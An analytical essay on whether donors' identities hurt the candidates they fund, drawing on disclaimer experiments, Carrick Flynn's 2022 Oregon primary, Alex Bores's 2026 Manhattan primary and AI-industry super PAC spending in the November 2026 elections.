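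Researchers can separate the donor's effect on voters from the candidate's by showing people the same ad and changing only who appears to have paid for it. Most of these studies have tested attack ads.

Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov showed ads about a fictional election to a large, geographically representative sample of American adults. Attacks from unknown independent groups worked better on balance than attacks from candidates, according to Washington Monthly (2012). *Attacks without Consequence* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three further experiments, which confirmed that a candidate can benefit when a party, or especially a group, does the attacking. The most likely reason was that many voters don't connect a group's ad with the candidate it helps.

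Telling voters who the donors are weakens this advantage. In a 2013 experiment described by Election Law Blog, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky varied how much people learned about the interests behind an unknown group's attack. People who saw the donors supported the attacked candidate more. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in 2015 that disclosure made a group's attack about as effective as a candidate's own. It made no difference whether the group relied on small or large donors, which is surprising if voters particularly dislike billionaires.

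The most detailed results come from *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016). The researchers paid 2,020 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 40 cents each to take a survey. Participants read about an invented state senate race, rated the candidates on a five-point scale and watched a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent. The researchers varied the notice at the end of the ad. One version named a group called USA Forward, another added that the group did not disclose its donors, and a third listed its top donors, two people and two companies that had each given between $1.1 million and $3 million. A fourth version came from the opposing candidate, and a fifth had no notice.

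Every version of the attack ad lowered the incumbent's rating by more than one point, and only 16 percent of participants would vote for him afterward. The group's admission that it hid its donors did little to weaken the ad. The incumbent did best when the opponent had signed the ad or the notice listed the top donors. In both cases his support was significantly higher than with the admission, but not significantly higher than with the ordinary notice.

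With about 290 people per version, only differences between versions of about six percentage points or more in support for the incumbent would be statistically significant. The study could therefore have missed a penalty of three or four points, enough to decide a close primary. The ad also criticized "special interests", which may have made people suspicious of outside money before they reached the notice.

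In this study, naming the donors made the ad less effective but did not make it backfire. Something similar may have happened in Oregon, where the stigma could have reduced Flynn's gain from the ads without leaving him worse off than he would have been without them.

But these experiments are closer to Protect Our Future's attack on Salinas than to the rest of its campaign. The PAC spent over 90 percent of its Oregon ad money praising Flynn. Voters can easily tell whom a group wants to help when it praises a candidate, so they may hold the donor against that candidate more readily than after an attack. The studies also didn't test a donor from the AI industry or a billionaire from outside the state.

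### Why a real race may differ from a survey

An effect that appears in a survey can vanish in an election because most voters never learn who paid. Participants in an experiment see the donor's name seconds before they answer. In a real race, voters may miss the notice of who paid for an ad, or the donors' names may be in an FEC report that comes out after the vote. Even those who learn the name may forget it before they vote.

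Participants also know only what the researchers tell them about invented candidates, so any new fact can change their minds. Many voters in Orange County, part of Foushee's district, had known her for decades. Flynn was more like an invented candidate because many voters first heard of him through the ads, so an experiment may predict the reaction to him better than the reaction to her.

The effect can also be larger in a campaign than in a survey. A survey mentions the donor once, in neutral words, while Flynn's rivals and the local press talked about Bankman-Fried for twelve weeks. They linked him to the candidate, a connection that Dowling and Wichowsky found many voters don't make on their own. The ads may have spread the complaint, because each one reminded people who had heard about Bankman-Fried that he was still paying.

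Some of the damage to a candidate may not depend on voters' opinions of the donor. People angry about the donations may withdraw endorsements, refuse to volunteer or persuade another super PAC to enter the race. If anger over Flynn's backers led BOLD PAC to spend more on Salinas, its ads could have won over people who had never heard of Bankman-Fried. An experiment on individual voters would miss these effects.

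### What would separate stigma from a weak candidate

After Flynn lost, a reader of Eth's essay proposed interviewing or surveying Oregonians about why they had not voted for him. Others replied with posts from Twitter and Reddit, but the people who wrote them may have had stronger opinions than the average voter. A proper study would test cases where the two explanations predict different results.

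| What to measure | Expected if the donor cost Flynn votes | Expected if he was only a weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Support before and after the donor becomes widely known | It falls, or stops rising | It doesn't change course |
| Support among voters randomly told who paid | Lower than among voters told nothing | About the same |
| Response to the same ad with an uncontroversial payer | Better | About the same |
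| Results of similar newcomers with other large donors | Better than Flynn's | Similar to Flynn's |

Random assignment is important because voters who already dislike a candidate follow bad news about the candidate's donors more closely. If a pollster only asked people whether they had heard of Bankman-Fried, those who had might well like Flynn less, but the poll wouldn't show whether they disliked Flynn before or after hearing about the donor. A good test would also tell a third group about Flynn's voting record, to show whether learning about the donor hurt Flynn more than an ordinary criticism did.

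Tests of whether voters punish candidates for their donors should take place during the campaign. Afterward, people who voted against the loser can say they didn't want a billionaire to buy the seat, which sounds more respectable than admitting they had never heard of him.

Such a study would need an unusually large sample. Suppose 18 percent of voters support a candidate and hearing about the donor lowers this to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, a pollster would need about 2,400 people in each group, or 4,800 in all. That is one in 15 of the people who voted in the Oregon primary. A poll of a few hundred voters, with a margin of error of four or five points, could easily miss a penalty large enough to decide a race like Foushee's in 2026.

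## The 2026 Manhattan primary: Alex Bores

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District on June 23, 2026, is the closest later parallel to Flynn's race. Donors worried about AI again spent millions on a Democrat running for a safe seat, and his opponents again told people to distrust the money. Unlike Flynn, Alex Bores already represented part of the district in the state legislature and faced a network of AI investors spending to defeat him. He finished about five points behind another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

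### An open seat on the East and West Sides

The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Eight Democrats ran to replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after 34 years in the seat. Lasher represented the West Side in the state Assembly and had worked for Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy with a large online following, and George Conway, a former Republican famous for attacking Donald Trump. City & State (2026) wrote in April that despite these celebrities, most people expected a contest between Lasher's West Side and Bores's East Side.

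Bores, 35, worked in technology for nearly a decade, including at the data company Palantir, before winning his Assembly seat in 2022. His RAISE Act gives the largest AI developers 72 hours to disclose a serious safety incident, and the state's attorney general can sue those that fail to report or that make false statements. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that Bores originally wanted a $10 million fine for a first violation, but the final law set it at $1 million. In a June 2025 poll, 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill. Lasher was one of its cosponsors.

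### How Bores became a target

On November 16, 2025, Bores learned in a phone call that Leading the Future would spend millions against him. Three weeks later, the group raised the amount to at least $10 million. In *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) wrote that the group's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him. He added that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI.

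Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political money, shared Neyman's view that the super PACs mainly wanted to influence other candidates. She told NPR that a junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law in the next few years.

Think Big, a super PAC that Leading the Future funds, began running the attack ads in December. An early one argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Another attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir while it had contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said ICE would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the group would run whatever campaign was most effective. Like Protect Our Future's ads about drug lobbying in Oregon, the ICE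 ad was unrelated to the policy its donors cared about.

It was also easy for Bores to answer, because Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, had cofounded Palantir. Bores said he had left the company because he opposed its work for ICE, and he sent the group a letter demanding that it stop making false statements about him.

Think Big had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by February 19, when the Public First network's Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). These dates contradict Leading the Future's later claim to The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, made a better version of the argument in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million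 proxy war*. He thought Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't supported state AI laws.

### Who spent what

Six super PACs did most of the outside spending. The early figures below come from their FEC filings and from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which is based on those filings.

| Super PAC | Purpose | Spent by early June | Latest total found | Main source of money |
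|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | $3.90 million | $15.03 million | Public First Action |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $1.90 million | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $0.58 million | Over $1.7 million | AI company employees |
| Think Big | Against Bores | $6.47 million | $8.16 million | Leading the Future |
| Stand for New York | For Lasher | $8.54 million | At least $8.54 million | Michael Bloomberg |
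| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | $1.94 million | Over $3 million | Hispanic political committees |

Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, supplied all but $1,500 of the $3.5 million that You Can Push Back had raised by May 31. He told The New York Times that Think Big's attacks disgusted him and that he wanted to be a counterweight. Bloomberg gave Stand for New York $10 million to help his former aide, according to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026).

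Nuestro PAC exists to mobilize Latino voters, but none of the leading candidates was Latino. City & State noted that one of the PAC's donors had recently received a large gift from Eric Schmidt's fund, and suggested that the attacks on Lasher might be part of the fight over AI. That is a guess, since nobody showed that Schmidt's money paid for the ads. Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* (2026) reported that Nuestro's past donors included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose name could still make a super PAC look suspicious four years after the Oregon primary.

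### Why the published totals differ

News reports put the AI industry's spending on the race at $23 million to more than $29 million, and an NPR report carried by WYSU includes both figures. The lower figure covers only the networks linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it matches the $23.2 million that Think Big and Jobs and Democracy spent. The higher figure adds other AI and technology groups. The four AI-related super PACs in the table spent about $28.2 million in total, so NPR probably counted some smaller committees too.

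Other totals are lower because reporters wrote before the last filings came in. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026), published on election day, gave a total of $27.83 million, including $19.4 million from the three super PACs supporting Bores. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) put the Public First network's spending at only $11 million. Jobs and Democracy, part of that network, reported spending $3.9 million by June 9 in its FEC filing, so almost three-quarters of its $15.03 million came in the last two weeks.

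That final figure could count some purchases twice. Citation Needed shows several identical Jobs and Democracy entries of $294,142 for June 15, which may be separate purchases or repeated reports of the same one. But according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the PAC had spent $20.07 million in total by September 30, including only about $3.5 million on ads in other races, so it could have spent $15 million on Bores.

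Each side exaggerated what the other had done. In his election-night statement, Bores said his opponents had spent over $10 million. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts the amount at $8.16 million. Leading the Future told The New Republic that Anthropic's allies had spent $21 million through five "dark-money super PACs". The amount was close, but the "dark-money" label was misleading for You Can Push Back, whose one big donor was publicly disclosed. The label fits Jobs and Democracy better, because that group got about three-quarters of its money from a nonprofit, Public First Action.

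The usual totals also leave out spending on the fight over Lasher. Adding Bloomberg's super PAC and Nuestro brings outside spending on the race to nearly $40 million. The groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Think Big spent attacking him.

### Both sides attack the donors

Bores used his opponents' spending as an argument for electing him. In his essay, he recalled Franklin Roosevelt telling a crowd in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of the rich. Bores called Leading the Future's spending "in its way, a credential". He and his staff reminded Democrats that its donors also gave to Trump. Dream NYC told voters in one of its ads who was funding Think Big.

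Leading the Future used the same tactic against him. In late May, Vlasto sent The Verge a statement, which it printed in Nguyen (2026), *AI tried to bury this politician*. He called Bores "bought and sold" by Anthropic, investors such as Larsen, "the Effective Altruist community" and a network of "dark money fringe tech groups". He added that anyone who thought backing Bores meant taking on billionaires was "either foolish or needs to do a quick Google search". He aimed the last remark at organizations and politicians considering an endorsement, who would pay more attention to a super PAC's statement than most voters would.

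Vlasto was mostly right about where the money came from. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million to a super PAC in the network, which passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Effective altruists supported Bores openly. One called him "the best politician in a generation" in *Consider supporting Alex Bores* and gave the legal maximum.

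The evidence that donors bought Bores is much weaker. He had got the RAISE Act through the legislature before he announced his campaign, and the super PACs came to his defense afterward. The donors chose him because he already agreed with them. A voter could still reasonably worry that they expected him to listen to Anthropic when its interests differed from the public's. But voters could judge Bores by a law he had written, while Flynn's critics and supporters in Oregon could only argue about what he might do.

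Bores's rivals made the same argument. According to City & State, they said Anthropic's reputation as the industry's "good guy" was public relations and that Bores would be beholden to the company. Some also suggested that Larsen's support would make Bores friendly to cryptocurrency, a suspicion Flynn had faced too.

City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026) found that almost half of the $2.2 million Bores had raised by the start of the year came from California. Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, supplied 17 percent of the total, slightly more than all of Manhattan. Lasher got 68 percent of his money from Manhattan, and Schlossberg got 41 percent. Lasher's campaign manager, Caroline Crowell, mocked Bores's reliance on Berkeley donors, saying, "We're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts."

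Bores had raised more than $260,000 inside the district, about as much as his main rivals. This was a small share of his total because he had raised so much elsewhere, so the percentages make his local fundraising look weaker than it was.

### Dream NYC and the fake accounts

Unlike Jobs and Democracy, which belonged to a national network, Dream NYC existed only to elect Bores. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $290,000 of the $402,510 it raised by the end of March, according to Transformer. An OpenAI employee who also works on AI safety later became another main backer, News Times (2026) reports, though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores.

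Dream NYC supports only Bores, and its few donors come from the circle that also funds his campaign, which raises the question of whether the two are coordinating. Shared supporters don't prove coordination, and the super PAC's filings list its donors but wouldn't reveal any conversations with the campaign. The FEC could not have settled the question during the campaign because it lacked a quorum. Nguyen observed that Bores's campaign carefully avoided talking about the super PACs linked to Anthropic.

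A few weeks before the vote, Schlossberg suggested on X that bots and fake accounts were working for Bores. Politico verified at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in Bores's favor and found evidence suggesting a connection to Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. Its reporters also questioned Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy to find out who was responsible. Bores could not legally direct any of these groups, although their campaigning carried his name.

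In the last days of the race, the Guardrails Alliance, a group formed by unions and technology workers, pledged $250,000 for ads backing Bores. Shaunna Thomas, one of its founders, said the group did not want to fight billionaires with "another set of billionaires". The pledge was less than 2 percent of what Jobs and Democracy spent.

### Polls and the result

The two sides released conflicting polls in March. Public First Action's poll had Bores ahead with 20 percent, Lasher at 19 and Schlossberg at 18. Leading the Future's poll had Schlossberg ahead with 23 percent, Bores at 11 and Lasher at 6. A poll for Conway's campaign also put Bores at 11. Prediction markets favored Lasher by a wide margin, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. At that point the two AI networks had spent only $2.55 million between them.

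In May an independent Emerson College poll found Lasher two points ahead of Bores. It was the last public poll Nguyen could find before election day, apart from some that mixed in prediction-market data. Jobs and Democracy did most of its spending after that, and so did Think Big, which had spent about $2.4 million at last count when Nguyen wrote about the poll. There is therefore no before-and-after polling comparison for most of the money.

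The Associated Press called the race for Lasher shortly after 10 p.m. on June 23. The unofficial count that night gave him 39 percent to Bores's 34, with Schlossberg a distant third. Lasher had not needed the AI companies' money, so he could reject it without offending anyone who had helped him. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

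Neither network got what it wanted. The industry had helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Lasher, also supported regulation. He had cosponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on new data centers. Public First, in Kovacevich's view, had wanted to be able to say that it elected a champion of AI regulation. Because Lasher's views were so similar to Bores's, a Bores win could also have achieved less for the donors, and estimates like Neyman's have to account for that.

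Leading the Future did not celebrate in public. When Axios asked about the result for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Vlasto said the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework for AI. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which advocates for AI safety rules, thought Leading the Future stayed quiet because it knew it had not caused the defeat.

### Did the attacks help Bores?

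Calvin also argued that the attacks had made Bores a contender. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and ended up "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Lis Smith, a New York political strategist, told Nguyen that few people had heard of Bores until the AI companies came after him, and called the publicity "a gift". Bores's campaign did not buy its first New York ad until May 11. By then Think Big had been telling voters for five months that he wanted to regulate AI, and for nearly as long reporters had been explaining who was paying for the message.

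Nguyen reports that in the campaign's own polling, Bores did better among people who had heard something bad about him. If that is right, the donors' identity helped him more than the accusations hurt him. But campaigns choose which polls to publicize, and voters who had heard the attacks may also have heard more about Bores from other sources.

Lasher's rise makes the theory less convincing. Between the March polls and election night, Bores gained 14 or 23 points, depending on the poll, while Lasher, whom the AI industry never attacked, gained 20 or 33. Each man represented part of the district in the Assembly, and voters who had not been paying attention in March may have settled on their own legislator. The attacks probably made Bores better known early in the race, when he needed donors and press coverage, but he might have finished second anyway.

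### Did friendly money cost Bores the seat?

On election day, Nguyen asked whether corporate money might be a liability even when it comes from the "good guys" of AI. In this race, a small effect would have been enough to change the result. The money would only have had to drive away about one in 15 of Bores's potential supporters if they all switched to Lasher, or about one in 12 if they spread out among all the other candidates. In Oregon, the same calculations gave a third and two-fifths.

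Bores fell about three points further behind between the Emerson poll and the election, while his allies were running large numbers of ads in the district. That is consistent with a backlash, but the change is too small to mean much. Over the same weeks, Think Big stepped up its attacks and Bloomberg's super PAC spent millions supporting Lasher. The late ads for Bores may also have had no effect, because most voters had already heard about him by June.

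Voters determined to reject super PAC money could have chosen Schlossberg, a famous candidate. City & State's list of the groups active in the race shows none supporting him. He came a distant third, though voters could have had other reasons to pass him over, such as his inexperience. Many may not have cared much about the AI fight. When The New Yorker informally canvassed the district the week before the vote, people were just as concerned with affordability, Israel, Trump and the future of their party. In a national survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues.

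### The value of Nadler's endorsement

Local support is the best explanation for Lasher's victory. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). The governor, the city comptroller and the Manhattan borough president also backed him. Prediction markets made him the favorite when one poll still had him at 6 percent, probably because traders expected his endorsements to matter once voters started paying attention. He had worked in the city's politics for years and raised most of his campaign money from residents of the district.

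The race was close enough that any of Nadler's endorsement, Bloomberg's ads, the Palantir attacks and distrust of Anthropic could have decided it. But the endorsements and Bloomberg's support can account for the result on their own, while a donor stigma can explain it only if voters noticed who was backing Bores and turned against him because of it. No published survey shows that they did.

### Bores and Flynn compared

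Bores did far better than Flynn even though more super PAC money supported him.

| | Carrick Flynn, 2022 | Alex Bores, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest office held | None | State Assembly member |
| Early money from local donors | $20,220 from named donors in Oregon | Over $260,000 from the district |
| Largest super PAC's spending in support | $10.45 million | $15.03 million |
| Main source of super PAC money | One cryptocurrency billionaire | Public First Action, Larsen and AI company employees |
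| Share of the vote | 18.4 percent | 34 percent |
| Distance behind the winner | 18.4 points | 5 points |

The most obvious difference between Bores and Flynn is experience. Bores could answer questions about his donors by pointing to his record, and his constituents already knew him. This fits Eth's view that Flynn's inexperience made his crypto problem worse, and Kaufman's advice to look for candidates who have already won an election, although Bores lost.

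The donors differed too. Bankman-Fried's money arrived in Oregon before most voters knew Flynn's name, and Flynn's supporters had to explain why a stranger in the Bahamas cared about the seat. Bores's allies could say they were responding to an attack. They also gave the reason for their support in their ads. The Public First network praised the RAISE Act by name in one ad, while Protect Our Future had presented Flynn as a friend to seniors.

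Bloomberg's role is a better test of what made Oregon different. Like Bankman-Fried, he was a billionaire who gave about $10 million to a super PAC supporting one House candidate, but Lasher still won. Bloomberg had been the city's mayor for years and Lasher had worked for him, so their connection needed no explanation. Voters who disliked Bloomberg could also see that the governor and the retiring congressman backed Lasher.

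## The November 2026 elections: which money voters turned against

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of the House and the Senate, and most candidates the AI industry had supported in close races lost. Koebler (2026), in *'There Is One Fight'*, interpreted the result as a rejection of Silicon Valley's whole worldview. AI safety donors had also spent tens of millions of dollars, so they needed to know more precisely which money voters had turned against. Voters who resent any billionaire in politics would resent these donors as much as the AI industry's. Voters who resent AI companies would object to Anthropic's money but perhaps not to Dustin Moskovitz's. If the administration's September attacks on effective altruism had worked, the movement's donors would have a problem that the industry's donors did not share.

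### Who spent the money

Two newer groups entered the general election, in addition to the Leading the Future and Public First networks. Both aimed to punish candidates with ties to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance started in June as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*), and it supported Bores that month. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, calls both groups "AI populists" because they think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself.

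Published totals for AI money differ, mostly because people counted different things. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, according to the Transformer figures that Gage uses. Groups that favor regulation or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Public First's larger spending on the Bores race accounts for about $7 million of the gap. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a higher total from Molly White's tracker, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million in the title of *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

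Donors gave even more. Leading the Future raised more than $140 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). That is five times what the AI industry's super PACs reported spending on candidates. The network ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank, and the FEC's figures for independent expenditures leave out staff, polling and ads that don't urge a vote for or against anyone.

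Totals can differ even for a single race. For Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, Gage found $3.2 million of Leading the Future's money in FEC records, while Stan reports $4.8 million. White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money, including what the groups spent in her primary runoff. Comparisons between networks are therefore safer when all the figures come from one tracker.

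### Results by funder

The table covers the candidates whom Gage, Curi and White name as beneficiaries or targets of each group. It leaves out Leading the Future's many safe seats. The last column shows how many results someone could have predicted by assuming every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose.

| Group | Candidates | Result | Predicted by party alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First network | Backed 4 Democrats and 5 Republicans | All 4 Democrats and 1 Republican won | 8 of 9 |
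| Leading the Future | Backed 2 Democrats and 4 Republicans | 1 Democrat won | 5 of 6 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Backed 4 Republicans | All lost | 4 of 4 |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 1 Democrat and 4 Republicans | All 5 lost | 4 of 5 |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed 6 Republicans | All 6 lost | 6 of 6 |

The Democrats who won with Public First's support were Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California AI bill that Newsom vetoed. The only Republican on this list who won with Public First's support was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and the network can claim little credit for his win. It spent $263,000 on his primary, while Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

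Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists: Graham's, Aaron Flint's in Montana and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina. Curi adds two more losing candidates whom the network backed, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez in California. The network's one notable success was Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who defeated Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with the industry, lost four Senate races.

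All 11 of the candidates that Guardrails and Tomorrow Together targeted lost. That total counts Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because both groups attacked him, so the targets were 10 people.

Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports, although most of the Republicans it backed had also lost. Leading the Future said it was committed to several elections and that 2028 would show "who actually cares".

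### How much the Democratic wave explains

If we assume that every Democrat won and every Republican lost, we get 27 of the 30 results in the table right. The three exceptions are Ricketts and two results for Gomez, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported and Guardrails opposed. Party therefore accounts for nearly all of every group's record, whether its donors made AI, feared it or wanted to punish the people who sell it.

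The Democratic wave was large enough to produce these results without AI money. By the morning after the election, the Associated Press had Democrats taking at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). By November 6, Democratic gains in the House had passed 40 seats. Rhett Marques, a Republican backed by Public First, lost in an Alabama district whose new boundaries favored his party. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas also lost, although he had become more skeptical of data centers before the election.

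Some published statistics don't account for the effect of the wave. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "AI boosters". But Republicans leaned toward supporting data centers, so most Republicans who lost would have been supporters anyway. The statistic would mean more if Newsweek had also shown that boosters lost more often than other Republicans in equally competitive districts.

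White calculated that in the competitive races called by the next morning, cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent more than $64 million of the losing total on Husted's race in Ohio. Outside Ohio, the two industries spent more on the winning side than on the losing side.

A list of winners and losers can't prove that AI money was harmless. Without it, Graham might have lost by less, and Buckhout might have come closer to beating the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. To find out, a researcher would have to compare Republicans who took AI money with similar Republicans who did not, and see whether the first group lost more ground since the previous election.

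### The race that party cannot explain

Gomez, a sitting congressman from Los Angeles, ran against Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Both were Democrats, which California's top-two primary allows. The wave could not help one over the other, so this race is a better test of AI money than any of the other nine that Guardrails and Tomorrow Together entered.

On October 7 Guardrails announced that it would spend $1.2 million on digital, YouTube and streaming television ads against Gomez, Flint and Feely. Leading the Future had supported all three. Gomez lost, though his race was still too close to call the day after the election.

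Gomez was in trouble before the ads began, so this is a less clear success than it first appears for the people who wanted to make AI money a political liability. A September poll had him statistically tied with Gonzales-Torres (Wu 2026, *California Dem faces election turbulence*). Voters who wanted someone further to the left, or someone new, already had a reason to choose her. In a race that close, the ads could have made the difference, but so could many other things.

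The race also shows that industry support doesn't reliably protect an incumbent, which may matter more to other members of Congress than the reason Gomez lost. Leading the Future had hoped to frighten legislators as Fairshake did in 2024. Legislators who accept its help now have to consider that doing so might attract an opponent's super PAC.

### What voters told pollsters

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) breaks this down into 23 percent who said crucial and 33 percent who said major. The 56 percent figure became the most popular evidence that AI had decided the election.

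The answers show that most voters had AI or data centers in mind, which would have been hard to imagine in 2022. They don't show which of the two voters meant, or whether either changed their vote. The question also wasn't about campaign donations, so someone who had never heard of Leading the Future or Anthropic could answer "crucial" because of a data center planned nearby.

Other issues mattered to more people than AI did. In the same poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same about the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked well above AI.

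The wording of NBC's question probably raised the 56 percent figure too. The polling firm TrueDot tested this in an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. If NBC's wording inflated its result by the same proportion, the 56 percent would fall to about 32 percent.

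Few voters name AI when pollsters ask for the single most important issue. In TrueDot's survey, 3 percent named data centers, which ranked 14th out of 15 issues. When the Republican firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These results are compatible with NBC's, since an issue can matter a little to most people and be the top concern of very few.

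Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centers in the same group as health insurers and drug companies. This result is closer to a measure of stigma. Many voters evidently distrusted the AI industry even though it hadn't decided their vote.

Local ballot measures show that distrust more clearly because they had no candidates or party labels. By Lundry's count, supporters of restricting data centers won 46 of 47 measures, usually with more than three-quarters of the vote. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed. But people can vote against a data center because it might raise their electricity bills without caring who pays for a congressman's ads. Support for restrictions was also much lower when a measure only changed the approval process and didn't mention data centers.

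CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) shows how little this distrust could change party loyalty. Most Republicans said in its exit polls that they opposed a data center in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by four survey researchers, suggests that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. The researchers' own survey found that 65 percent of Americans opposed a local data center, which is better evidence that the industry is unpopular than that it hurt Republicans in the election.

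### Effective altruists, billionaires or AI companies

Candidates' ads also suggest what campaigns thought voters disliked. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about AI or about holding technology companies to account, and estimates that they spent about $60 million on these ads. From 2020 to 2024 it had found two ads that mentioned Big Tech.

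The most common ads connected technology companies and data centers to high prices or to corruption in Washington. Others were about children's safety, insurers using AI to deny care, or the dangers of AI itself. Tech Oversight doesn't describe effective altruism as a theme. Ads about the movement could still have run, because the group was looking for attacks on technology companies, not on the donors who want to regulate them. But the omission suggests that Democrats, at least, had found a target that voters recognized more easily, as Flynn's rivals did with cryptocurrency.

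The results give no sign that the September campaign against effective altruism hurt the candidates its donors supported. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and the Republicans it backed lost to Democrats, whose voters had little reason to share the White House's dislike of the movement. If the label put off Republicans, the damage should have appeared in Republican primaries, but Marques won his, with $960,000 of help from Public First, before the September attacks began. The network had also announced a $15 million project in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Republican politicians who might accept that kind of help in 2028 will now have heard their own president's officials attack the movement.

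Some ads attacked billionaires. One linked Nevada's governor to Trump's rich donors, such as Elon Musk, and another linked an Arizona congressman to Jeff Bezos. In a sign of the same mood, supporters of taxing the rich won all three income tax measures on state ballots, according to a Fortune headline.

But some candidates with billionaire backing won. Rutinel won after a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had supported Bores, spent $977,000 on his primary. Lasher won in Manhattan with $10 million in support from Bloomberg. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and that $30.8 million of it went to winners. These super PACs also lost some expensive races, including one in Illinois, where they spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton,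 a Democrat running for the Senate.

That leaves AI companies as the most likely target. The ads were about them, voters wanted a crackdown on them, and campaigns sometimes attacked opponents over the money. One ad in North Carolina criticized Buckhout for the support she received from an AI super PAC. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline", a nickname that worked without mentioning a donor.

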